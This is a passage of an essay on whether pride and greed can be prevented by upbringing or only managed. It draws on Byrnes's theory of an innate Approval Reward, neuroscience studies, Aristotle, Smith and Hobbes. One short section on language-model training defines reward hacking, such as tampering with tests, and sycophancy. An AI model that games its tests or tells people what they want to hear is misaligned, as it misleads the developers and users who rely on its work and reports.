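# Can base desires such as pride and greed be prevented from forming, or only managed once they exist?

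## What the dispute is about and what would settle it

Most traditional lists of vices include pride and greed. Pride here means wanting to be above other people and wanting them to think so. Greed is wanting ever more than one has. One view holds that the right ethics and upbringing can prevent these desires from forming. The opposing view holds that they form because other people's approval rewards us, so parents and societies can only restrain them or turn them to better use. Thinkers have also disagreed about whether pride is a vice. *Pride* (Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm, 2023), a review of the psychological research, notes that Augustine and Aquinas both thought it the most fundamental of sins, while Aristotle admired the proud man and saw virtue in claiming what one deserves.

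An eight-year-old wins a spelling contest. At dinner she announces that she beat the whole class, mentions that her cousin went out in the first round, and tells it all again when her grandmother calls. One observer says her family taught her badly. They cheered whenever she came first and said little when she worked hard or helped somebody, so she picked up a desire that better teaching would have prevented. Another observer says she is learning, as every child does, that admiration feels good. Her parents could have changed what she boasts about or taught her to boast more gracefully, but she would still want to be the one people admire.

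Both observers can agree that she learned to want this. They disagree about how much of the lesson her family controlled.

### Desires, feelings, habits and acts

A base desire is a standing want that people usually count as a vice. It persists, whereas an emotion comes and goes. Psychologists mostly study pride as an emotion, the feeling that follows when someone credits herself with a success. Tracy and colleagues give the example of a lottery winner, who feels joy, and a winning athlete, who feels both joy and pride. They divide the emotion into authentic pride (feeling accomplished and confident) and hubristic pride (feeling arrogant and conceited). The desire called pride is different from either, since a person can want for years to be above others but hardly ever feel proud because she keeps losing. The difference between desire and emotion is easier to see with greed. In studies from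 Tracy's laboratory, greedy people felt a burst of authentic pride after buying something new, but it soon faded. The researchers suspect that this is why they go back to buy more.

A habit can exist without a desire behind it. If a girl says "I'm the best" only because everybody at home talks that way, a month with relatives who talk differently might end the habit. But if she says it because she wants to be admired, she will tend to find another way to get admiration. If boasting is forbidden at the table, for example, she might leave a certificate where visitors will see it.

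Counting boasts is a poor way to measure pride, because people can boast out of quite different desires. In *Social drives 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) gives a made-up but recognisable dialogue in which an eight-year-old begs an adult to watch him beat a videogame boss. The adult says before and after that he doesn't care, yet the boy beams and thanks him. Byrnes thinks the boy assumes that the adult finds the game as thrilling as he does, and isn't trying to impress him.

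### Prevention, channelling, suppression and transformation

Prevention means arranging what a child learns so that the desire never forms. Channelling leaves the desire in place but changes what satisfies it. For example, a girl still wants to outshine her cousin, but now by being more generous. Suppression also leaves the desire in place but blocks the conduct it leads to, so the girl wants admiration as much as before but does not boast.

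To an observer, suppressing a desire can look exactly like preventing it. According to research summarised in *The direct way may not be the best way*, children come to use and understand modesty and self-promotion as tactics at around age eight. A girl of that age who stops boasting may no longer want to be above others, or she may still want that but have noticed that people respond better to modesty.

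A fourth possibility is that a desire forms and later turns into a different one. In *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre imagines an adult who gets a child to play chess by offering 50 cents' worth of candy a week, and another 50 cents' worth for a win. As long as only the candy counts, the child has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes that in time the child will come to care about what chess itself offers. *Missing the point?* (2026), a blog post on the same book, names tactical awareness and strategic imagination among these goods, and explains that a player can gain them only by playing to the game's own standards, so cheating cannot win them. Similarly, if the spelling champion becomes absorbed in words and gradually stops caring who came second, nobody prevented her pride and nobody is managing it. Each side can claim such a case, because the outcome is what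 the believer in upbringing wanted, but the base desire came first and helped bring it about.

### Reward and what grows out of it

The second observer's diagnosis depends on a theory of learning. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) uses "reward" to mean a signal inside the brain, which can be good or bad. A hungry mouse gets reward signals from eating cheese, but the cheese itself is not a reward. The reward function is the rule that determines when the signal comes and how strong it is. In an animal this rule is innate. It counts pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and Byrnes guesses that it includes dozens of such items. Learned desires form through experience of these signals. Whatever the animal had in mind just before a good signal comes to seem good in itself, and the animal starts to pursue it.

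An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the same division as one between a mostly hardwired part of the brain that issues the signals and another part that learns from them. The essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls its details far from validated.

When the girl spells a hard word and her grandmother beams, several things are in her mind at once: the word, the effort, the cousin she beat, and the delighted face. Over many such evenings, whatever reliably comes before the good feeling gains strength and the rest drops away. Someone who believes in upbringing will say that adults set much of this pattern. If they beam at effort and never at the defeat of a cousin, the effort is what gains strength. An opponent will answer that the delighted face is there whatever the adults beam at, so a want for admiration forms regardless of what they choose to admire. I think this disagreement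 accounts for most of the dispute about people.

Outside evidence supports part of each position. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history. According to Tracy and colleagues, children first feel pride when parents praise them, later when teachers and peers do, and eventually without being praised. Byrnes goes further than the others and proposes an innate "Approval Reward", which fires when people we value seem to feel good about us or when we imagine that they do. He says a thought can be enough to set it off, as when someone realises an hour late that a puzzling remark was a compliment.

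### How developers train a language model

The same vocabulary applies to the training of AI systems. A language model is a program that continues text, and its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing. Nothing at this stage labels the conduct in the writing as good or bad, so the model is trained to predict a boast in a novel in the same way as a sermon against boasting.

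Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on example conversations in which an assistant answers as they would like, so that it learns to predict those answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores may come from people's ratings, often through a second model trained to imitate the raters, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

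Developers thus choose both the text and the reward function, while no parent chooses a child's innate rewards, but developers can still choose badly. In reward hacking, a model scores well without doing what the developers meant to measure, for instance by tampering with the tests its code has to pass. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it.

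### Four tests

To decide which of the girl's two observers is right, it would help to know whether the desire varies with upbringing, whether it returns when training stops, whether good conduct continues when nobody is watching, and whether removing the desire also removes something people value.

If upbringing decides whether people come to want to stand above others, families and cultures that admire different things should produce people who differ in how much they want it, and some people should hardly want it at all. If the desire grows out of admiration itself, it should appear wherever people admire one another, and upbringing should decide only whether they want to excel at, say, spelling or piety. Finding the desire everywhere would not quite settle the question, because it could still be learned everywhere. *Everything you want is learned and that changes everything* claims that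 social acceptance merely feels like an innate need, because rejection leads to isolation and danger in nearly every culture and so nearly every childhood teaches the same lesson. On that view, a sufficiently unusual childhood could leave the lesson out, though it is hard to see how any parents could provide one. Outward modesty doesn't settle much either. Tracy and colleagues report that villagers on a remote Fijian island, where norms largely suppress displays of status or pride, associated the proud posture with high status as automatically as North American students did. The finding concerns what people recognise rather than what they want, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring people's desires from their manners.

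Suppose the girl's school gives a prize for modesty for one year and then drops it. She should stay modest if the teaching changed her desire, and start boasting again if it only hid the desire. Byrnes thinks a learned desire lasts only while it predicts reward, so his account favours a relapse. Once the prize ends, modesty is no longer rewarded, but admiration feels as good as ever. How quickly she relapses depends on how closely desires keep tracking the reward function. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he considers an artificial system whose desires stop updating at some point. A desire could then outlast the reward that produced it. The prize itself might also cause a relapse. *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* cites earlier research which found that rewarding children for kindness can make them less kind, because they attribute their kindness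 to the reward.

Unwatched conduct is the cleanest test of whether a base desire is successfully suppressed, but it cannot show that the desire never formed. A child who plays chess only for candy cheats when the adult leaves the room, while someone who never acquired the base desire should behave the same alone because she has nothing to hold back. But a proud child may also behave well alone, because pride can produce good behaviour even when no one is watching. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes distinguishes a "desire to be noticed following the rules" from the pride people take in following them unobserved, and he traces that pride to approval as well. He is less sure how long it would last without any risk of discovery. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he argues both sides. As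 the pessimist, he says that when he is tempted to lie, he is stopped by imagining getting caught and feeling ashamed. As the optimist, he replies that people also care how they would look to a cartoon character, who will never catch anyone.

The two sides also disagree about whether pride can be prevented without weakening effort and kindness. Believers in prevention need this to be possible, while their opponents doubt it because they think the same reward drives both pride and the good behaviour. *Social drives 2* treats the wish to help a friend and the scramble for credit as one motivation, going well in the first case and badly in the second. Daniel Sznycer, a psychologist whose work Estrada reported for the University of California, Santa Barbara, calls the feeling of pride an internal reward that draws people towards acts others will value. *The expression of self-conscious emotions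 and their motivational and communicative function* offers some evidence from an experiment in which children aged three to five who helped an adult tidy a table afterwards helped, shared and comforted more than children who had not. The task was meant to induce pride, but it also induced other pleasant moral emotions, so the effect can't be attributed to pride alone. The distinction between authentic and hubristic pride gives believers in prevention some support. Tracy and colleagues find that authentic pride goes with agreeableness and conscientiousness and hubristic pride with their opposites, which suggests that a person might have much of one and little of the other. These are correlations, though, and they don't show that any upbringing can remove the wish to be above others while preserving satisfaction in good work.

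### What "prevented" can mean

People who say that an upbringing prevented pride may mean that the desire is absent, so that no circumstances would bring it out; that it is weak and loses to other wants; or that nothing has triggered it, as with a child who has no rivals and no audience. Byrnes lists several ways in which another person's disapproval can fail to hurt, such as not paying attention to that person or considering them unimportant. In those cases the underlying reward is intact and would work again in different company. He contrasts this with sociopaths, in whom he conjectures that the reward itself is very weak or missing. If he is right, trying to get rid of pride by removing the pleasure in approval could make people more like sociopaths.

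If nobody in a village boasts, a believer in upbringing might offer this as proof that pride is preventable, while a sceptic might reply that a few prizes and an admiring crowd would soon bring it out. Both could be right if the believer counts a weak or untriggered desire as prevented and the sceptic claims only that the desire is present. To find out whether pride would emerge, someone would have to introduce the prizes and the crowd, or follow villagers who move to town.

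## How a reward for social approval could produce pride and greed

Prizes and an admiring crowd could bring out pride in modest villagers only if they found admiration rewarding. Steven Byrnes thinks that nearly everyone finds admiration rewarding, that this reward is innate, and that both pride and much of what people call decency grow out of it. If he is right, parents who try to prevent pride are working against a reward they cannot switch off.

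### From a grandmother's smile to pride

When the spelling champion gets a hard word right, her grandmother beams at her and the girl feels good. According to Byrnes, she feels good because her brain has detected that someone who matters to her is pleased while thinking about her. If her grandmother had winced, the girl would have felt bad, since Approval Reward can also be negative.

Only some people's smiles have this effect. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first posted in 2024, Byrnes mentions that his nine-year-old craves his parents' laughter and admiration but barely cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. Byrnes used to think that people want admiration from those they admire. He now thinks the desire depends on how much seems to be at stake in dealing with someone, which would explain why a compliment from a boss can thrill even an employee who only mildly likes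 her.

Imagined approval may be rewarding too. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why a brain might reward mere thoughts. If only the sight of a big spider felt bad, someone who saw one could close his eyes and feel better, and he would soon learn that spiders are harmless as long as he isn't looking. A safer design lets the bad feeling spread from seeing a spider to believing that one is near. Byrnes thinks social rewards spread in the same way, so the girl can enjoy her grandmother's delight while her grandmother is in another town. In his account, the thought stays attractive because it produces actual reward, whereas a mere expectation of reward would fade if nothing followed it.

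Imagined approval is much weaker than real approval, but it is available at any moment. Byrnes therefore thinks people fall into a habit of checking how they would look to others. He guesses that some do it 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. For example, when somebody important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he feels an urge to reread it. He eventually concluded that he was imagining the other person reading each paragraph and liking it.

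Byrnes describes pride as what these small doses of imagined approval feel like. If a boy's friends like baggy jeans, he feels a little pride when he puts on a pair. The same reward can make contempt pleasant, because he also feels pride when he mocks a stranger in skinny jeans, which his friends would have enjoyed.

The reward for social approval also affects which desires people regard as their own. Byrnes imagines someone who likes reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire the outdoors, he will probably think of the walks as what he truly wants and of the reading as a bad habit. If his friends are bookish, he will probably think the reverse. Byrnes suggests this happens because thinking about oneself nearly always involves some idea of how one looks to others, so the desires people endorse on reflection tend to be the ones others admire.

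Byrnes explains why people want admiration, but pride also includes wanting to be above others. The desire for admiration can partly explain this if admiration goes mostly to whoever comes first. A girl whose family beams only when she wins will come to want winning. But people can also be admired for being kind or funny, which doesn't require anyone else to lose.

### Which parts are speculative

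Byrnes proposes a brain circuit that could do the first step. The circuit has to let the grandmother's opinion of the girl's spelling trigger an innate reaction, even though genes cannot contain information about this particular grandmother or about spelling.

In his solution, innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and eye contact. When one of them fires, the girl's brain stops attending to the state of her own body for a fraction of a second, so any feeling her cortex represents in that moment is likely to be one she associates with the person in front of her. Other cells turn that person's apparent pleasure into pleasure for the girl if she sees the person as a friend, or into displeasure if she sees an enemy. A brief jump in alertness, which Byrnes calls phasic arousal, strengthens the effect when the encounter feels important.

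This circuit makes her want admiration because eye contact and being spoken to trigger it especially strongly, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. The circuit isn't specific to admiration, and when it fires while the other person is thinking about something else, the result is closer to compassion.

Byrnes acknowledges that parts of this account are guesswork. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he calls the innate detectors and the brain's ability to generalise from them solid, and he feels "pretty good" about his explanation of how the brain reads other people's feelings. He considers the circuit that turns those feelings into reward much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". He guesses that some of its cells are in the hypothalamus, but nobody has identified them. The figure of 10,000 glances a day is also a guess. Most of his evidence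 that people behave as the theory predicts comes from everyday life, and it would still hold if he were wrong about the brain circuitry.

### The virtues that come from the same reward

People look forward to telling a friend good news. Byrnes thinks this is simply because the friend will be happy while talking to them. The same reward makes people keep promises when their friends value honesty, and criticise liars, since that also leads their friends to associate them with honesty. But it can also encourage them to take credit for work they didn't do or hide a mistake. Which of these behaviours people learn depends on what those around them approve of and what they can get away with.

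On Byrnes's account, removing the approval reward would not remove all kindness, because a separate Sympathy Reward makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant, whether or not the friend is thinking about us. In *Social drives 1*, however, he argues that sympathy alone would often work badly, because when a friend's pain hurts to watch, the easiest remedy is to look away. He suggests that people pay attention anyway partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, since others would admire them for it. He thinks approval also explains why people who relieve someone's suffering end up feeling better than they did before they noticed it, whereas sympathy alone should only relieve their discomfort.

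Sympathy can also lead us to override what people want for themselves. If a good enough antidepressant existed, sympathy would give us some reason to slip it into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually stops us, because the friend would be furious if she found out, and so would everybody else.

So the reward that produces pride seems useful in ways that sympathy isn't. That is a reason to keep the reward, but people could still try to change what is learned from it, and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* leaves some room for that. Byrnes asks there why some people care a great deal about admiration and little about others' welfare if both concerns come from one circuit. He answers that it depends on when the circuit usually fires. In his example, an imaginary woman named Phoebe hardly reacts to people she glimpses or overhears but reacts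 strongly when someone looks her in the eye, so she learns mostly to want admiration. He attributes this to her low arousal, which sounds like inborn temperament. Someone who thinks upbringing matters could reply that parents also affect how often a child notices the feelings of people who aren't looking at her, for instance by having her help care for a baby brother. Byrnes doesn't discuss that possibility.

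### A worked example

How long would good teaching last against a reward like this? The following example is invented, and its numbers come neither from Byrnes nor from any study. Let V be how good or bad boasting seems to the girl, on a scale from −1 to +1. Each time she boasts and receives a reward r, V changes by this rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the difference between what she got and what she expected. The learning rate α determines how much a single experience changes her expectation. Psychologists have used rules of this general form since Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed one in 1972 to describe conditioning in animals.

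Suppose her parents have taught her that boasting is shameful, so V starts at −1. Let α be 0.2, and suppose each boast wins her admiration worth +1. The first boast moves V to −1 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.6. The second moves it to −0.28, the third to about −0.02 and the fourth to about +0.18, at which point boasting seems good to her.

If she never boasts, V stays at −1, because the rule changes V only after a trial. Her parents' teaching then succeeds completely, even though boasting would have been rewarded. If she boasts on 5% of the occasions that invite it, four trials take about 80 occasions on average, or less than three months at one occasion a day.

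Her parents could also try to change the reward. If a fraction p of her boasts win admiration worth +1 and the rest earn a frown worth −1, V will average about 2p − 1, which is positive whenever more than half her boasts are admired. Parents will find p hard to control once she spends her days at school. She may also learn separate values for separate audiences, and be modest at dinner but still boast in the playground.

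V here is the value of a single act. A girl who never boasts may still find that leaving a certificate on the table gets her the same admiration. To keep the desire for admiration from forming, her parents would have to keep her from trying anything that brings admiration, including things they approve of.

### Trials that nobody sees

Imagined approval makes this much harder. Lying in bed, the girl pictures telling her class about the contest and seeing their impressed faces. Suppose each daydream is worth only +0.3 but changes V in the same way as a real boast. V starts at −1 and rises above zero at the seventh daydream. Her parents have had nothing to correct, since she hasn't boasted to anyone.

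Whether pride can be prevented depends mainly on whether imagining admiration is itself rewarding. If it is, teaching cannot stop a child from trying out boasts in her imagination. If it isn't, or if daydreams don't affect what people go on to want, a child who is kept from boasting for long enough might never discover that it is rewarding.

Those who believe upbringing can prevent pride have a good answer, which is that a person may imagine people who disapprove of her boasting. If her parents have taught her well, she may picture her grandmother's disappointment when she imagines herself boasting. The reward is then negative, and each daydream makes boasting less attractive. Byrnes's theory allows this, since he thinks imagined disapproval hurts. The dispute therefore depends partly on whose reactions she imagines.

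Parents will probably lose control over whose approval a child seeks as she grows up. Daydreaming about an admiring class is more pleasant than daydreaming about a disappointed grandmother, so she has a reason to return to the first daydream and drop the second. Her audience also changes with age. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds tend to find 40-year-olds embarrassing and 17-year-olds impressive, so they take their norms from the 17-year-olds. If those 17-year-olds despise boasting, she may stay modest, but probably because she wants them to admire her.

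### Whether childhood lessons last

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (RL is short for reinforcement learning), Byrnes argues more generally that learned desires follow the rewards people get now, whatever happened to them in childhood. He describes people as learning throughout their lives, first what feels rewarding around their parents, then around their friends, and later as adults. He thinks this is usually more accurate than the view that children learn certain ways of thinking and acting and keep them for life, because people move house, change jobs and fall in love, and so try many ways of living at least briefly. If something suits them, they will probably come across it eventually.

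He relies mainly on twin and adoption research, but he also points to changes in culture. Most Americans once opposed gay marriage, for example, and many of the same people later came to support it. This shows that adults can change their minds about what deserves approval. It is weaker evidence that base desires can change, since the wish for approval could have stayed the same and even helped change their minds.

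Byrnes also doubts that parents control the rewards during childhood. A child who enjoys a defiant thought is rewarded immediately and for exactly that thought. This might happen 3,000 times a day, while parents might praise her a few times a day, though these numbers are only illustrative. Praise often fails to reward the intended thought or behavior, because parents can't see what a child is thinking and don't catch everything she does, and some children find praise annoying. Byrnes admits that he can't yet explain why defiance would be innately rewarding.

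He allows for exceptions, such as childhood phobias, which sometimes last into adulthood, and regional accents, which usually do. The phobias fit the worked example well, because someone who is terrified of dogs avoids them and so never has the experiences that would change his mind. A successful moral upbringing might work the same way, by making boasting so shameful that the child never tries it.

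A commenter on *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* argues that there are so many possible ways to live that people may not discover ways very different from their own within a lifetime, even if nothing prevents it. People also choose surroundings that reward what they already want. A child who learns early that applause is the best thing in life may go into politics, where applause is plentiful. Byrnes has accepted in discussion that people sometimes never try things they would have loved, but he regards this as the exception. He is probably right about admiration, because a child can hardly get through a week of school without being admired or passed over.

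If desires do follow present rewards, pride should also fade in an adult when the people around them stop rewarding it, though it might last a long time in someone who finds imagined approval rewarding. Upbringing alone would then not prevent pride permanently, because pride could form later if other people began to reward it.

### How far greed fits

Byrnes says little about greed, but Adam Smith connected wealth with admiration in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith asks why people work so hard to become rich when a labourer's wages can meet their basic needs. He answers that people notice the rich and overlook the poor. "It is the vanity, not the ease, or the pleasure, which interests us", he writes.

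Combined with Approval Reward, this explains one kind of greed. People look at the rich with interest and approval. A boy who sees this imagines them looking at him the same way, and money becomes attractive because it comes just before the good feeling, first in his imagination and later in fact. This also suggests why he never has enough. Eating removes hunger, but a new car stops being impressive once the neighbours have one. Tracy's laboratory found that greedy people feel a brief burst of pride after buying something, which fits this pattern but doesn't show that pride made them greedy.

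If this is right, greed should be easier to prevent than pride. Groups differ in what they admire, and a child raised among people who admire learning or piety might have little reason to want a fortune. She would still want admiration, so an opponent of prevention would say her desire had been channelled rather than prevented. Smith was not hopeful, because he thought the tendency to admire the rich and powerful was widespread and corrupted people's moral judgement.

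Greed can also come from fear of going without, and then approval has little to do with it. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that people keep seeking more power partly because they can't be sure of keeping what they have without getting more. A woman who went hungry as a child may fill a cupboard with tins and hide the key. She isn't seeking admiration, and might be embarrassed if anyone knew. Money or food became attractive to her because getting it was followed by relief from hunger or fear.

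The two kinds of greed should respond to different things. A reliable income and a full larder should gradually calm someone who fears want, but would do little for someone who wants to be richer than his brother-in-law. Having to keep wealth secret would put off the man who wants to be noticed, but might suit the woman with the tins. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because a miser who hides his money can still imagine how impressed people would be. Still, a theory based on approval seems to explain only part of greed. Fear of want is another part, and parents and governments can often reduce it.

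### What brain imaging shows about praise

There is fairly direct evidence that praise works as a reward. In *Processing of Social and Monetary Rewards in the Human Striatum* (2008), Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato scanned people's brains both while they won money in a simple gambling game and while they read what they believed were strangers' impressions of them. Good impressions increased activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain involved in learning from reward, and the active areas overlapped with those that responded to money.

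In *Processing of the Incentive for Social Approval in the Ventral Striatum during Charitable Donation* (2010), the same three researchers had people decide whether to donate money to charity, sometimes with observers and sometimes without. People donated more often when they were watched. Just before the choice, activity in the ventral striatum was high when people were about to donate in front of observers and when they were about to keep the money unobserved. This fits the idea that people weigh approval against money, and that they expect to lose approval if others see them keep the money.

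In *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self relative to gains for others predicts social media use* (2013), Dar Meshi, Carmen Morawetz and Hauke Heekeren found that people used Facebook more intensively if their nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, responded more strongly to praise for themselves than to praise for somebody else. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), by Björn Lindström, Martin Bellander and colleagues, analysed more than a million social media posts. People posted more quickly when likes were coming in at a higher rate, as a model of reward learning predicts. This result supports Byrnes's claim that what people pursue keeps changing with current approval, at least for posting.

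These scans are strong evidence that adults find approval rewarding, but they don't show whether the reward is innate or learned. Money also activates the striatum, and people learn to want money. Byrnes places his proposed circuit mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem and treats the striatum as part of the learning system, so the scans don't test his circuit either.

### Could people learn to value approval?

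Haggeo Cadenas argues in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* that babies could learn to value approval for its own sake, without any gene for valuing it. A contented caregiver brings a baby food, warmth and gentle touch, while an angry one may make loud, unpleasant noise. Babies use general learning abilities to pick up such patterns from very early on. They come to treat a parent's good mood as good in itself, much as they learn that chocolate is good and fire is bad.

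If the desire for approval is learned, it might be preventable, but nearly every baby who survives has been fed and held by somebody, so almost everyone would learn it. Adults offer a more promising way to test whether the desire is learned or innate. If approval matters only because it once came with food and warmth, Byrnes's rule for learned desires implies that it should lose its appeal for adults when it no longer brings them anything. Yet people seem to go on enjoying praise from strangers who will never do anything for them. That favours an innate reward, though the test is imperfect because praise still often brings practical benefits.

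Cadenas also explains why evolution might have favoured people who respond to approval, whether by instinct or by learning. A scolding can teach someone to avoid a poisonous mushroom without the harm of eating it. An experienced neighbour can frown at a farmer's technique straight away, when the farmer may otherwise have to wait a year to see whether it works. A good reputation also matters a lot to people who own little, because it determines who will hunt and share food with them.

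### Objections from other drives

The desire for approval cannot easily explain how people began to punish each other for breaking norms. If everybody knows that honest people get angry at liars, then getting angry at a liar is a good way to look honest. But before anybody had noticed that pattern, an angry outburst would have won no approval, so the desire for approval would not have produced the pattern.

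Byrnes has replied with a two-step model. In the first step, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to pick one. Beth's arguing for sushi threatens to make Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone grows up seeing such conflicts and learns that people get angry about what they dislike. In the second step, Carol wants to impress Doris, who values honesty, and can do so by getting angry at a liar. Cadenas describes a plausible early case of the first step, borrowed from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. When a group hunts together, everyone can see who takes too much meat and has their own reason to resent it. Byrnes's reply seems sound, but it requires giving up the idea that approval alone explains norms. Byrnes also hasn't worked out how someone changes from friend to enemy.

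**Dominance.** Some people want others to fear them more than they want to be liked. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes agrees that this is probably a separate drive. He uses the distinction between prestige, which people give freely to those they admire, and dominance, which they concede to those who could hurt them. A rat that rolls onto its back is conceding dominance. An animal that makes others submit gets food and mates without fighting for them, so natural selection would favor animals that enjoy it when others submit.

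This limits what Approval Reward can explain about pride. It can explain why people want to be thought well of, but the desire to be above others may also come from the drive to feel feared. A school that taught children to admire only kindness might greatly reduce boasting without changing how its bullies behave. Bullying may not even involve the friendlier feelings that approval depends on, because a bully can enjoy the submission of someone he regards as an enemy.

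Some writers treat status, rather than approval, as the goal of social behavior. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), argue that much of what people do for stated noble reasons also serves selfish motives they hide from themselves, with the pursuit of status prominent among them. Robert Trivers had argued in *The Folly of Fools* (2011) that people evolved to deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. If status is the goal, someone brings Zoe good news so that she will think more highly of him. Byrnes thinks that Zoe's pleasure attracts him and that the gain in status is a side effect. Byrnes also rejects a special instinct for self-deception as implausible neuroscience, and explains flattering self-images by the habit of imagining how one looks to others.

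The disagreement about status matters for prevention, although Byrnes calls it minor because both theories predict nearly the same behaviour. If people want rank itself, satisfying one of them frustrates the rest, because only one person can be first. But a whole class of children can get what they want at once if they want others to be pleased with them, and adults then have far more room to steer them away from wanting to win.

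**Curiosity and power.** Jacob Cannell, who writes about the brain and machine learning, thinks Byrnes attributes too much to genes. In exchanges with Byrnes, he has argued that people are born with curiosity, a drive towards empowerment, a few basic emotions such as anger, and some capacity for empathy. Empowerment roughly means being able to affect what happens next. Formally, it is the most information that a person's choice of action can carry about the future state of the world, so someone whose choices make no difference has no empowerment. A person with high status can get more done, so anyone who wants empowerment will learn to want status. Cannell explains guilt as regret produced by empathy, and revenge as what people plan when they are angry.

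This explains greed rather well. Money can be exchanged for almost anything, and Cannell points out that people quickly learn its value. He says that drives like hunger are soon satisfied, while there is no obvious point at which a person has enough ability to affect the world.

Byrnes objects that people often seek revenge even when it ruins everything else they want, which is odd if they learned to want revenge because it was useful. Anger could explain this, and Cannell accepts that anger is innate. A better objection is that people differ greatly in how much they care about others' opinions, and these differences don't match differences in general competence. Some people with sociopathic traits are very successful at pursuing difficult goals and seem to feel little shame. If people learned to care what others think just by being capable, these people should have learned it too. Cannell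 could answer that they lack empathy, but empathy alone doesn't obviously make anyone want approval.

If Cannell were right, a child would want to rank above others because high rank gets her other things she wants. Her parents could then weaken the desire by giving rank no advantage at home, but this would work only if she never noticed how much advantage it brings everywhere else.

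## Arguments that ethical upbringing can keep such desires from forming

Some philosophers have thought parents can do much more than keep rank from bringing advantages at home, but they disagreed about how. Aristotle wanted to shape what children enjoy, and the Stoics wanted to correct what people believe about honour and money. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described how a tutor might keep a boy from comparing himself with anyone. The Chinese philosopher Mencius thought everyone is born with kind impulses, which can grow strong enough to keep greedier ones in check.

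### Training what a child enjoys

Aristotle argues in *Nicomachean Ethics* that moral virtue comes from habit. People become just by acting justly, as they become builders by building, and they become bad builders by building badly. A stone, by contrast, will not learn to rise even if someone throws it upwards ten thousand times. He concludes that the habits people form in childhood make "all the difference".

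Aristotle argues that a person can act justly before she is just, as someone who doesn't know grammar can write a grammatical sentence by luck or because somebody else suggested it. A just person knows what she is doing, chooses it for its own sake and does it from a settled character. So a spelling champion who compliments her cousin only because her mother is nudging her under the table is practising generosity without yet being generous.

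With enough practice, the girl should come to enjoy complimenting her cousin. Aristotle judges character by what pleases and pains people, and he agrees with Plato that the right education teaches children to enjoy and dislike the right things. The girl may notice that her cousin cheers up and that the two of them have more fun afterwards. After many such evenings, she might want to compliment her cousin even when her mother is out.

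In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares two people who both behave well. The continent person has bad appetites but refuses to follow them, while the temperate person has none and would take no pleasure in the things the continent person has to refuse.

Someone who never became proud and someone who restrains their pride act alike, so it is hard to tell them apart. Aristotle's discussion of courage in Book III of the Nicomachean Ethics suggests one way. He thinks sudden danger reveals character better than danger people can foresee, because they have no time to calculate. By the same reasoning, a girl's face when her cousin unexpectedly beats her at cards is better evidence of whether she is proud than the gracious speech she prepared for prize-giving. It may even be better evidence than her conduct in private, since pride can also make her behave better when no one is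 watching.

However, Aristotle promises this complete absence of bad appetites only for food, drink and sex. He says that people who love honour or are upset about losing money are neither temperate nor self-indulgent. He calls people incontinent about honour or gain only because their condition resembles true incontinence. His reason is that honour, victory and wealth are worth wanting for their own sake, so people go wrong only by wanting them too much or in the wrong way.

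Aristotle wants children to grow up with the right amount of desire for honour, which he calls proper pride and places between vanity and undue humility. He describes the proud man as someone who thinks himself worthy of great things and is right. This man gladly does favours but is ashamed to receive them, because receiving one makes him the inferior. He still wants to be above other people, so even Aristotle's best-educated citizen has some pride, which Aristotle does not regret.

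Aristotle does think some feelings, including spite and envy, are wrong in any amount. So he could tell the girl's parents that she may enjoy winning, but that with a good upbringing she would take no pleasure in her cousin's early exit.

Aristotle argues that appetites grow stronger with exercise, so a child's should be few and moderate, and a tutor should direct them. He doubts that families can manage this alone, because a father's commands lack the force of law. He wants laws to regulate children's upbringing and continue to regulate adults, and he thinks Sparta was almost the only state to have tried this. He considers it mostly useless to argue with people who lack good habits, since they have never experienced the better pleasures and respond only to fear. He suggests that even with every good influence, we should perhaps be satisfied with "some tincture of virtue".

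Aristotle's demand for laws covering the whole of life fits Byrnes's view that desires follow the rewards people get now, since adults would need less supervision if good habits lasted on their own. But Aristotle also says that habit is hard to change because it comes to resemble nature, and he seems to think that a few well-raised people become reliable. He would expect such a person to stay generous after moving to a city that admired only winners. Byrnes would expect her to change unless she avoided the people who admired winning or kept imagining the approval of those who raised her.

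### Correcting what people believe

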